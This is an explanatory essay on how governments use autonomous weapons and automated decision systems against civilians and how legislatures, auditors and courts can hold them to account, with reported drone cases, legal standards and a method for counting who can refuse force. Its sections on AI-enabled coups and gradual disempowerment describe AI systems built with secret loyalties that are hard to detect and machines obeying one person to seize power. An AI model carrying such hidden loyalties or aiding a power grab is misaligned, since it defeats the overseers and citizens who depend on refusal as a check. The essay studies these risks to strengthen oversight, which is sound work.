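# Government use of autonomous weapons and automated decision systems against civilians, and how it can be held to account

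## What the systems are, and what oversight normally consists of

Autonomous weapons and automated decision systems take over part of a choice that a soldier, police officer or civil servant used to make alone. Weapons apply force, while decision systems sort people for arrest, deportation or benefit cuts, and sometimes for attack. Ministries buy the two from different suppliers under different laws, but with both it is difficult for overseers to establish what a person decided and what the machine did.

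An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets from sensor data (camera images, radar signatures, heat) without a further human decision. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, and Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) use similar definitions, although Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty against these weapons. A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose flight and weapons a person controls from a distance. Semi-autonomous weapons fall between the two. They may guide themselves for part of the flight, but they attack only targets that an operator has selected.

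An automated decision system is software that decides, formally or in practice, how a public body treats a person. The software decides in practice if an official signs every letter but never departs from its recommendation. In human review, a person checks a machine's output before anyone acts on it. This is effective only if the reviewer has the time, information and authority to reject the output.

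### From human-operated to autonomous

The small first-person-view (FPV) drones used in the war in Ukraine are at the human-operated end of the range. Their pilots watch live video from the drone's camera until impact.

In the next kind of system, the operator picks the target and the machine finishes the attack. The ordinary version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian strike drone made of foam and plywood, works this way. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, the operator locks on to something in the picture, and a simple vision program keeps the drone pointed at that patch of contrast and movement, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The program follows the object without classifying it as a tank or a bus.

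In some systems, software proposes and a person approves. The Israeli army's Lavender reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants for officers to confirm. Judges in many American courts also read a software-generated risk score before setting bail. Other systems act unless a person stops them. Phalanx, the US Navy's gun against incoming missiles, can run in this mode. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, questions how much such supervision is worth when the machine works faster than a supervisor can follow.

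The Israeli Harpy is among the most autonomous weapons, and has been able to find and destroy enemy radars without an operator since the early 1990s. Among decision systems, Australia's Robodebt scheme was nearly as autonomous. It averaged welfare recipients' yearly income and raised debts against them, largely without an official checking.

A product's place on this scale depends as much on its settings and its operators' orders as on its engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission while a person only watches. But Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that an operator must approve each attack. The same article discusses the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which a 2021 United Nations report described as being used in Libya against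 retreating forces with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was autonomous, but its manufacturer disputes that.

Loose labels also inflate the count. GIGA describes heavy deployment of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza, Yemen, Iran and Sudan, but its examples include the Switchblade and the Shahed-136, and it lists both as having a human in the loop. An overseer does better to ask whether the machine could select targets alone, whether orders allowed it to, and whether someone had set it to do so on the day in question. The answers are usually in different documents: the maker's specification, the rules of engagement and the mission file.

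### Where autonomy stands in late 2026

Most attack drones still need a person to choose the target. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, according to CSIS, and drones used at that scale have so far relied on machine vision only for the last stretch of the flight. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* described lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development. It also said that US policy does not prohibit them, contrary to a common belief.

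The main exception is the V2U, a Russian drone that circles until it finds a target. CSIS judges that Russia has probably fielded it as a fully autonomous weapon. Specimens that Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other link to an operator, and the onboard computer reportedly ran an image-recognition network that could identify vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. CSIS also reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. This is a very grave case if the drones acted unaided, but an operator may have been involved, since specimens from June and July 2025 still carried mobile-network modems.

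#### The test near Bakhmut

Around the middle of 2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly sent out ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine, in what their supplier called "Terminator mode". The drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked whatever the software found. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described the test to *New Scientist* in June 2026. The ten drones sent back no video. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the Ukrainians inspected the area afterwards with piloted drones and concluded that the ten had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck.

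The only source for this account is a man who makes drones for a living, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kyiv had reason not to, because Ukraine bans drones from making the final choice of a human target by themselves, though officials were discussing with manufacturers how far to relax the ban. The account is still plausible, since the components are ordinary and the claim is modest, but nobody can recover what the software classified its targets as.

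#### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, is better. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station there, and one of them killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. In August *The New York Times* published an investigation that drew on Ukrainian air-defence officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, about six drones flew together. They had cameras but no antennas, and gave off no radio signal. The experts found a Jetson Orin inside, a minicomputer made by the American chip company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. It was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images the drone used to hold its course and the code that specified which kinds of object to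 attack.

Operators had sent the drone to that particular station. Its software, trained on images to recognise objects such as propane tanks, was supposed to choose the exact point of impact near the end of the flight. Before reaching any such object, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

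The finding comes from one side in the war, and Russia has not acknowledged the attack, as Yildirim noted in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (2026). Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. A missing antenna does not prove that a drone was autonomous, because a drone can fly to fixed coordinates with no operator and no intelligence on board. *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) also reports that Russia is testing a Molniya on a glass-fibre tether, which needs no radio either. The list of object types in the code makes autonomy the best explanation. A Ukrainian defence adviser found that the autonomous Molniya carries a circuit meant to destroy it when someone opens the cover, so investigators may not get such a list again.

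The Insider reported that Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called this the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. It may not have been the first such case, because the CSIS study had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U.

The drone in Zaporizhzhia was searching for tanks, not selecting people. Human operators chose the station, and the three died because the drone flew into a wall during its search. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that the operators chose "a target category, not a victim". The quadcopters near Bakhmut came closer to selecting people, if Kokhanovskyy is right that they would kill everything they detected. But nothing in either case suggests that the software could tell a civilian from a soldier or find a particular person. Governments that use machines to pick out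 individuals do so with software that draws up lists, which people then act on.

Both events took place in war. When governments use armed drones at home, a pilot nearly always flies them, as in the Haitian government's campaign against gangs. Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to reach police forces too. For now, anyone reviewing a domestic drone killing can expect to find a pilot, a commander and perhaps a target list.

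### Two standards for lawful killing

The law-enforcement standard is the human-rights rule that lethal force is lawful only when strictly necessary to protect life. It derives from the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966. Two UN texts for police, from 1979 and 1990, set out the rule in more detail. Human Rights Watch breaks it into three tests, all of which an officer must meet. Force must be necessary, it must be proportionate to the threat, and lethal force must be a last resort.

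The European Court of Human Rights applied a strict version in *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot dead three members of the IRA, the Irish republican armed group, believing that the suspects could set off a car bomb by remote control. None of the three was armed, and the car held no bomb. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what their superiors had told them, and cleared them. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, because the planners had let the suspects into Gibraltar and had presented guesses to the soldiers as facts. This reasoning is very relevant to cases where the guess comes from software.

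The laws of war, which apply in armed conflict, are looser than the standard for policing. They allow attacks on fighters, even one who is asleep and threatens no one at that moment, whereas a police officer could not lawfully shoot a sleeping suspect. But they also require distinction (attack only fighters and military objects), proportionality (expected civilian harm must not be excessive against the expected military gain) and precaution (verify the target, and choose means that spare civilians). In Zaporizhzhia, these rules apply first to human decisions about whether the petrol station was a military target and how to keep bystanders out of the blast.

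The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reports that a United Nations inquiry applied this standard to Russian drone attacks in southern Ukraine and found war crimes and crimes against humanity, though an inquiry cannot convict anyone. It says FPV pilots there have hit plainly civilian targets so often that residents speak of a "human safari". The pilots could see whom they were about to hit, so they would find it hard to claim a mistake. An autonomous drone that sends nothing back does not leave that proof of what anyone knew.

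Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons could hardly ever meet the law-enforcement standard, since they misread tone and expression and cannot talk a frightened person down. Part of this argument is a prediction about technology that better sensors may weaken. The requirement that force be a last resort is a stronger objection, because a drone that can only explode cannot try lesser force first. Supporters of autonomy reply, in GIGA's summary, that machines are free of the stress that leads soldiers to commit atrocities, but this argument is about battlefields and does little to justify police use.

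### The domestic overseers

Domestic oversight means checks on the executive by bodies inside the state. In most countries, several bodies share this work, and each has one main power.

| Overseer | Power | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Authorise | Pass or refuse the law or mandate that makes the use legal |
| Budget committee; local council for local police | Fund | Grant, cut or attach conditions to the money |
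| Auditor, ombudsman, internal watchdog | Inspect | Demand records, question staff, publish findings |
| Court | Judge | Declare a use unlawful, halt it, award compensation |
| Whoever appoints the official: head of government, mayor, police board | Dismiss | Remove the minister, commander or police chief |

Constitutions vary, and some bodies hold more than one of these oversight powers. Some parliaments, for example, can also vote out the government. The arrangement is weak because each power depends on another. An auditor can read the files but usually cannot stop the use of a system. A court can stop it, but only after someone brings a case with evidence, and a budget committee mostly knows what the ministry has told it.

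The power to inspect matters more with autonomous weapons because an attack may leave no video and no operator's log. Foreign investigators in Zaporizhzhia had to work from debris. The unit that launches a drone has the target list, the loaded maps and the launch order before take-off, and a domestic inspector with a legal right to demand them could learn more from them than from wreckage.

### Under-regulated governments

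A government is under-regulated in a given field if there are few effective limits on its use of force or surveillance there. A limit is effective if someone other than whoever is using the force or surveillance can enforce it. The term applies field by field because the same state can be strict in one and lax in another. For example, Russia's draft law on artificial intelligence would put civilian systems under close state control but, as CSIS notes, exempts defence and security.

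A democracy can also under-regulate a single field. The United States has independent courts and a legislature that controls military spending, but its main rule specific to autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the situation. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, and in a 2026 memorandum the president ordered it to review and update the directive within 90 days.

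## Count who must agree before force can be used

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement an action needs. The Pentagon's directive does not need Congress's agreement, so Congress is not a veto player over it. Constitutions create some veto players, such as a parliament that must approve a deployment. Others have no formal standing, such as police officers. If they all refuse a chief's order to clear a crowd, the crowd is not cleared. An overseer who counts only the parliament misses the officers, who are the ones automation mainly replaces.

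The worry that machines could remove this check predates the machines. The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, repeated a forecast that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". The date was badly wrong, but her reason for taking the forecast seriously still holds. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), an essay by Roger Berkowitz, quotes the passage in which she argued that no government has ever rested on violence alone. Even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers who keep working for him. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, by letting one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased.

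### Selectorate theory

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues, sets out a theory of whose support a leader needs. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explained it again in a 2022 Harvard Growth Lab talk, *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*. The selectorate is everyone with at least a formal say in choosing the leader, which is the citizens in a democracy and the royal family in Saudi Arabia. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

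Leaders keep that support by providing public goods, such as roads, which benefit everyone, and private rewards, such as opportunities for corruption, which benefit only coalition members. Private rewards cost little for a coalition of a few hundred people but become unaffordable for one of millions, so leaders with large coalitions rely more on public goods.

Supporters also stay loyal because they are easy to replace. A rival can promise them large rewards but cannot commit to keeping them on after taking power. Suppose a state has $100 million to hand out, a selectorate of 100,000 people and a winning coalition of 1,000. A rival who shared out all the money would give each member of a new coalition $100,000. But a supporter who defects has only a 1 in 100 chance of a place in that coalition, so the offer is worth $1,000 to him. The leader can match it for all 1,000 supporters with $1 million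 and spend the other $99 million as he likes. If he needed a coalition of 50,000, matching the rival would cost $50 million. On this reasoning, a leader is safest with a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the logic. Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, reran the regressions from the 2003 book. The book's method for separating the effect of coalition size from that of democracy in general attributed everything the two had in common to coalition size. Once Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy directly, most of the important findings disappeared, and the result on government spending reversed, with larger coalitions associated with lower spending. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith published a new indicator of coalition size in 2022, according to a list of papers from the Russell Sage Foundation (2024),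 and in their talk that year they reported that torture declines as coalitions grow. An overseer can still ask the theory's central question, which is whose withdrawal would bring the leader down. But the evidence is too weak to predict how much worse a government will behave if its coalition shrinks by a given amount.

A member of the winning coalition is not necessarily a veto player over a particular use of force. A finance minister whose support keeps a president in office may never hear about a drone strike. Conversely, a technician who can ground the drones for an afternoon has no power to bring down the government.

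### Roff on autonomous weapons

Heather Roff, who researches autonomous weapons, applied the theory to them in a 2016 post on the Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. She asked what a dictator would do with such weapons at home, when most of the debate concerned wars between states. She expected the weapons to spread as drones had, and expected states that could not build them to buy them openly or on the black market.

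A dictator has to keep the people who carry out his repression content with money, status or other favours, and he has to worry that they will change sides. He doesn't have to reward an autonomous weapon or worry about its loyalty. If he links it to software that follows people's movements, faces and online activity, it could find opponents as well as attack them. Roff argues that he could also turn such weapons on his own coalition, whose members would then support him out of fear, so he could stop buying them off.

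Roff anticipated the objection that this is science fiction. On this view, leaders need large bureaucracies, and the people in them want something in return for their support. She accepted that this was true of nearly every regime to date. But those regimes also relied on people to terrorise the population, so we can learn little from their history about a regime that does not. She also considered the objection that people eventually rise up against constant terror. She answered that this would depend on the regime's money, foreign aid and technology, and that a few successful regimes would be enough to attract imitators.

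Because such a regime has no precedent, there is also no evidence that it would last. A reader commenting under the post made a more modest version of the argument, which is stronger because it doesn't require autonomous weapons. Remotely steered riot-control robots would already reduce the number of loyalists a regime needs, because a few armed guards could supervise a building full of unarmed operators. This version applies to the remotely piloted drones that governments use against civilians today.

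### Replacing soldiers and officials

Roff's argument is about a dictator already in power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research institute Forethought, extends it to people who want to seize power, including in established democracies. At present, anyone who stages a coup has to persuade soldiers to take part. The report considers AI that outperforms the best human experts and can control robots and drones good enough to replace soldiers altogether. If engineers made such machines loyal to one person, that person could stage a coup without human supporters.

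Davidson and his co-authors do not expect this to happen by default, because there would be pressure to make military machines obey the law. But they give several reasons why it might. A head of state is often also commander-in-chief, and can reasonably argue that the weapons should obey him. In one of their scenarios, developers train robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do when authorities disagree about what the law is. During a war scare, the military may deploy the machines before checking them. The plotters would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units stayed out.

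Officials can obstruct a government too, by delaying an order, refusing it or telling a journalist about it. Software that replaced them would do none of these things unless someone had designed it to. Forethought is especially concerned about this happening in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. It also warns that developers could build secret loyalties into a system, and that these would be very hard to detect. Nobody could then count the veto players correctly, because no organisation chart would show who really commanded the weapon.

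Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the check can also weaken without a plot. Soldiers, police and intelligence officers can restrain a government by refusing particular orders, as individuals or as whole organisations. They may also overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, if it does too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Replacing them with machines weakens both restraints, and better surveillance may let the state break up a protest before it grows. Governments would adopt the machines because rival states are doing so, and because software costs less than staff and does not take bribes or build up a following of its own. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the result might look good for a while, with less crime and better services.

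Their historical comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and so has less reason to listen to its citizens. This supports only part of the argument, because it shows what can happen when a state doesn't need taxpayers, but no state has yet been able to do without soldiers. Rulers of oil states still spend some of the money on keeping their armies loyal.

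The coup scenario requires machines far more capable than those that existed when Forethought published it. Gradual disempowerment can happen without such machines, because a government can automate one post at a time. How much automating a post matters depends on whether someone else could have replaced the person who held it.

### The arithmetic of obedience

Suppose a government gives an unlawful order to 100 units, and each independently obeys with probability 0.95. That probability is invented. We would need historical records to estimate how often real soldiers and officials refuse.

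Suppose each of 100 units has a 95% chance of obeying an order, independently of the others. If the order needs all 100, it succeeds with probability 0.95^100, or 0.6%, because at least one unit almost always refuses. If it needs only 60, it is practically certain to succeed, since about five units refuse on average and the government can spare 40.

If five drone operators replace the 100 units, an order that needs all five succeeds with probability 0.95^5, or 77%. If any three of the five can do the job, the order fails only when at least three refuse, so it succeeds 99.9% of the time. All these figures come from the same formula. If an order needs at least k of n people, and each obeys with probability p, its chance of success is the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n.

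Cutting the force from 100 indispensable units to five indispensable operators raises the chance that an unlawful order succeeds from 0.6% to 77%. Making people replaceable can weaken protection even more than reducing their number. Five indispensable operators still stop nearly one unlawful order in four, but if any 60 of the 100 units are enough to carry out an order, the units stop practically none. Even a few spare units make a large difference. If the government can do without any five of the 100, the order succeeds 62% of the time, and if it can do without any ten, 99%. An overseer therefore has to ask whether each person is replaceable, as well as how many people there are.

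The same arithmetic shows the value of requiring a person whom nobody can replace. If any three of five operators can fly the mission but only one particular officer can release the weapons, and that officer obeys 19 times in 20, the order succeeds at most about 95% of the time. Requiring a second such officer as well lowers that to about 90%. These reductions are small, but they would be much larger if the officers were independent enough to refuse more often.

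### When people refuse together

Real soldiers do not decide independently, because they share barracks, commanders and rumours, and watch what the others do. In the extreme case, all of them refuse together 5% of the time and all obey otherwise. Each unit still obeys with probability 0.95, but the order now succeeds 95% of the time whether it needs 100 units or any three of five operators, so 100 people who always agree are no more of a check than one person.

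A middle case is more realistic. Suppose nine orders out of ten trouble nobody, and everyone obeys them. The tenth is an order to fire on a peaceful crowd, and each unit is as likely to refuse as to obey. Average obedience over the ten orders is still 0.95, even though the chance that a given unit obeys the order to fire is only 0.5.

| What the order needs | Success if refusals are independent | Success if all refuse together or not at all | Success of the tenth order |
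|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 units | 0.6% | 95% | Almost 0% |
| Any 60 of 100 units | Almost 100% | 95% | 3% |
| All five operators | 77% | 95% | 3% |
| Any three of five operators | 99.9% | 95% | 50% |

A large force with many spare members is a strong check on an order that appals half of them, even though it looked useless as a check in the first calculation. Getting at least 60 heads in 100 coin tosses is unlikely, while getting at least three in five is as likely as not. The size of a force therefore matters most when doubt is widespread, which is also when a government has most reason to want a smaller one.

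The calculation leaves out soldiers' tendency to follow one another. In a 2025 AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a minority of an army can take over a country. Nobody in the army wants a bloodbath, so soldiers try to be on the side they expect to win. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. If no one contradicts them, the other units join them, even if most of those units preferred the old government.

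A unit that merely stays in barracks may therefore have no veto. Davidson makes the same point about machines, arguing that if 10% of military systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the plotter would win. An overseer should separate the people whose help an operation needs from those who would have to step in to stop it. Programming a weapon to do nothing in unclear cases prevents it from resisting a coup as well as from helping one.

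Machines that run the same software are the clearest case of correlated decisions. A thousand drones with one program count as one unit, because whoever controls the updates decides for all of them. A shared program could protect civilians if it refused unlawful orders. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude AI models should behave, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have historically needed. Claude is supposed to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic makes the request. The document states what the company wants, so it is not evidence of how a model behaves under orders. A government might also buy a different model, so software counts as a veto player only if the government can neither retrain nor replace it.

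### Engineers, suppliers and remote operators

People still have to build, program and repair the machines, and they could refuse to do so. Berkowitz argues in the Hannah Arendt Center essay that programmers and electricians are a weaker check than soldiers and secret agents, because they do not arrest or kill anyone and so can justify their work to themselves far more easily.

Engineers also make their choice earlier than soldiers, who can refuse when the order comes and the target is in view. If an engineer agreed months ago to work on a drone and resigns after learning what the police did with it, the police can still fly the drones they have. Similarly, a supplier who withholds spare parts has no effect until the stock runs out. Some suppliers may not know who their customer is. Nvidia had no say in the Zaporizhzhia attack, although its minicomputer was in the drone. A supplier has much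 more power if the weapon depends on a service it runs from day to day, such as a satellite link or software on its own servers, because it can cut the service off at once.

Another objection is that each operator has more power when there are fewer of them. One drone pilot out of five does have more leverage than one soldier out of 100 if nobody else can fly the mission, but the smaller number of people who could refuse is hard to make up for. Each of five indispensable pilots would have to refuse nearly two times in three to stop orders as reliably as 100 indispensable units that each refuse one time in 20.

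Pilots are often easy to replace. The comment on the Duck of Minerva post points out that remote operators would be fewer, could be monitored by software, and could work in a few guarded buildings. If one hesitates, a supervisor can give the controls to the person at the next desk. An infantry company that refuses an order is a bigger problem for a government because its soldiers are still armed and on the street.

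But the records that help a supervisor identify a reluctant operator can also help an inspector investigate the supervisor. Remote piloting can leave video, login times and messages that a foot patrol may never produce. Their value depends on who keeps them, for how long, and whether an outside body can demand them. An overseer with access to these records may restore some of the protection lost when the force became smaller, but only after the first strike.

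Another objection is that disobedience can also harm civilians. Some soldiers kill people their superiors told them to spare, and machines might do this less often. Replacing soldiers with machines could therefore make civilians safer where undisciplined troops are the main danger. The case for keeping many people who can veto the use of force is strongest where the danger is an unlawful order from above.

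### How to list the veto players

An overseer should count the people who must agree to one use of one system, such as a city police force's use of armed drones against suspected gang members. A count for "the drone programme" is too vague, because different people can stop different operations.

1. Write down every step between the legal authority and the use of force. This includes the purchase, the target list, the order, the launch, the choice of target and the release of the weapon. Put a named person or office beside each.
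2. Ask what would happen if that person refused tomorrow. If the operation would stop, he or she is a veto player. If someone else would take over, record how long that would take. A delay of ten minutes protects hardly anyone, but a delay of a month may outlast the crisis.
3. Check what the person knows when making the choice. A pilot who sees live video can object to a particular strike. Someone who charges the batteries can only object to the whole programme.
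4. Merge people who would almost certainly decide together, and count all machines with the same software as one.
5. List separately anyone who could step in and stop the operation although it does not need their help, such as a judge or a rival force.
6. Repeat the exercise for the way the government did the job before, then mark each veto player as removed, weaker, unchanged or new.

The answers should come from duty rosters, access permissions and contracts, which are more reliable than organisation charts. If the rules require two people to release a weapon but one of them knows both passwords, the overseer should count one veto player.

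The table below applies the method to an invented case. A police force used to raid a district with 40 armed officers and is now considering drones. The entries show how each drone plan differs from the raid.

| Person or body | Raid by 40 officers | Remotely piloted drone | Semi-autonomous drone | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor, who must authorise the operation | Veto | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
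| Person who chooses the target | Officers on the spot | Weaker: a pilot whom a colleague can replace in minutes | Weaker: an operator whom a colleague can replace in minutes | Removed: software chooses |
| Person who carries out the attack | Officers, of whom the force can spare some | Weaker: the same pilot | Removed once the operator has locked on, unless he can still call it off | Removed once someone has switched it on |
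| Technicians | Little influence | New: can ground the drones for days | New | New |
| Supplier | Little influence | New, if it controls a link or software | New, on the same condition | New, on the same condition |

The mayor has the same formal power in every column, so a review of formal authorisation alone would find no change. The veto players lost are among the people who choose the target and carry out the attack. The new veto players are further from the attack and know less about it.

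Counting who must agree also works for decisions that involve no weapon. Australia's Robodebt scheme largely removed the official who could have looked at a file and decided not to send a debt letter. With an autonomous weapon, the last people who can refuse while knowing anything about the target are those who approve the target description and search area, and those who switch the weapon on. An overseer needs their names, their reasons and a record of who would have taken over if they had said no.

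## Ask whether soldiers and officials really refuse

Counting the people who could refuse an order is useful only if some of them would. Human Rights Watch (2012) assumed that some would when it called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that such weapons would lack the human qualities that help to check the killing of civilians. In an essay on the same subject, Tom Malinowski, then its Washington director, named leaders who fell, or never took power, because their troops would not fire on the people: the Soviet coup plotters of 1991, Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali in Tunisia and Hosni Mubarak in Egypt. He did not say who had refused, which matters here because automation replaces some ranks and leaves others in place.

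### Moscow, Belgrade, Tunis and Cairo

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin held out in the Russian parliament building. A major, Sergei Yevdokimov, turned his few tanks round to guard the parliament. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's commando unit, told their commander that they would not storm it, and senior generals stalled. The coup collapsed on the third day, with three protesters dead. One of those generals, Pavel Grachev, had earlier helped to plan the takeover, so it is hard to tell how much the officers acted from conscience and how much from calculation.

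In Serbia, the key refusal was negotiated. The day before protesters stormed parliament on 5 October 2000, the opposition leader Zoran Đinđić met Milorad Ulemek, the commander of the secret police's special operations unit. Ulemek agreed to hold his men back unless the crowd attacked them. The army also stayed out, and Milošević conceded on 6 October. A Serbian court later convicted Ulemek of organising Đinđić's murder in 2003, so respect for human life was probably not his motive.

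General Rachid Ammar, the Tunisian army's chief of staff, probably never received the order to shoot that he is popularly believed to have refused. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) describes soldiers climbing out of their armoured vehicles to pose with demonstrators, but the police had already killed many people by then. On the day Ben Ali fled, a police lieutenant colonel, Samir Tarhouni, detained members of the president's family at the airport on his own initiative.

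In Egypt, the refusal came from the army's leaders. The army announced on 31 January 2011 that it would not use force against the protesters, and eleven days later its senior generals removed Mubarak and took power. In August 2013, after a second coup, security forces killed more than 800 people in a day while clearing protest camps in Cairo.

The people whose decisions mattered in these accounts were officers, from a major to a chief of staff, and a force of autonomous weapons would still have officers like them. But officers refuse partly because they doubt their troops will obey. Croissant and colleagues describe commanders' fear that discipline will collapse if they order soldiers to attack a peaceful crowd. A general with autonomous weapons would not have that fear, so automating the lower ranks could change his decision even if he can still refuse.

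### How often armies refuse, and what follows

Croissant and colleagues searched the years 1946 to 2014 for cases in which a mostly peaceful movement demanded a dictator's departure, the police failed to contain it, and the dictator needed the army. They found 40. In 15 of them the army refused to use large-scale force or sided with the protesters, which they call a loyalty shift. Their list of cases gives these totals:

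| Army's first response | Cases | Leader gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale violence | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 | 1 (one case not scored) |

Armies turned against the dictator about half the time, but most dictators fell even when the army fired on protesters. Croissant and colleagues infer that a protest large enough to make the army choose sides is itself a sign of a weak regime. The larger difference came afterwards, when democracy was much more common where the army had changed sides.

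The best-known estimate of the effect of refusal is far larger. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compiled 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to topple a government, end an occupation or secede. Peaceful campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They also recorded whether the security forces defected, meaning that they failed to carry out orders on a large scale, beyond a few desertions. They estimated how defection changed the outcome, allowing for factors such as the type of government and foreign support.

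Among 94 peaceful campaigns, defection multiplied the ratio of successes to failures by about 46. If we leave partial successes aside, that would raise a campaign's chance of success from 50% to about 98%. Stephan and Chenoweth describe this as making success 46 times more likely, but the figure applies to the ratio, not the probability. About 48% of the successful peaceful campaigns succeeded without defection. In violent campaigns, defection had no statistically significant effect.

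This does not prove that defection causes success, because a police commander who sees ministers preparing to flee has good reason to stop shooting, and the government might have fallen anyway. Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections up to the end of a campaign without recording the order of events, and they warn that their design cannot establish causes. They also found, contrary to their expectation, that peaceful methods did not significantly raise the chance of defection.

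Their measure may have been too coarse. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that peaceful campaigns make some kinds of disloyalty more likely, including shirking and open criticism of the regime, while desertion and switching sides are more likely in violent campaigns. Shirking is probably the safest way for a soldier to refuse, and it is also the kind of refusal that replacing soldiers with machines removes most completely.

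Other researchers have challenged the comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns, which Chenoweth and Stephan developed in a 2011 book with the same title. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the book's eight main regressions and found a statistically significant advantage for nonviolence in only five. In simulations, adding a single failed peaceful campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main result. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found that the book had misreported some results in ways that favoured its argument. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026. In August they released a working paper, listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*, with a title that describes the evidence as "surprisingly strong".

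For an overseer, the campaigns missing from the data matter more than this dispute. The data rarely include protests that police crush on the first afternoon. Adding them would not weaken the link between defection and success, and might strengthen it, but it would lower the share of protests in which anyone refused.

Refusal may also have become rarer. Of the eight cases that Croissant and colleagues found between 2011 and 2014, four armies fired on protesters, three staged coups, and one, Tunisia's, shifted its loyalty. The Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard's Ash Center reports that governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements for democracy since 2010.

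### Beijing, Syria and Iran

In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators on a spoken order. His superiors removed him, a military court sent him to prison for five years, and his army marched in under other officers. Soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people, according to Croissant and colleagues, and some estimates run to thousands. A few soldiers fraternised with the crowd, but no intact unit defected. Xu's refusal did not stop the crackdown because his superiors could replace him despite his high rank.

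In Syria, the Assad family had filled sensitive military posts with relatives, fellow Alawites and members of other minorities. In 2011 Bashar al-Assad sent his most reliable units against demonstrators who came mainly from the Sunni majority. Many soldiers later deserted, but he kept enough loyal troops to fight on. Malinowski had written that even Assad must consider that his troops had a breaking point. The war had killed hundreds of thousands of people by the time they reached that point in December 2024, when the army collapsed as rebels advanced.

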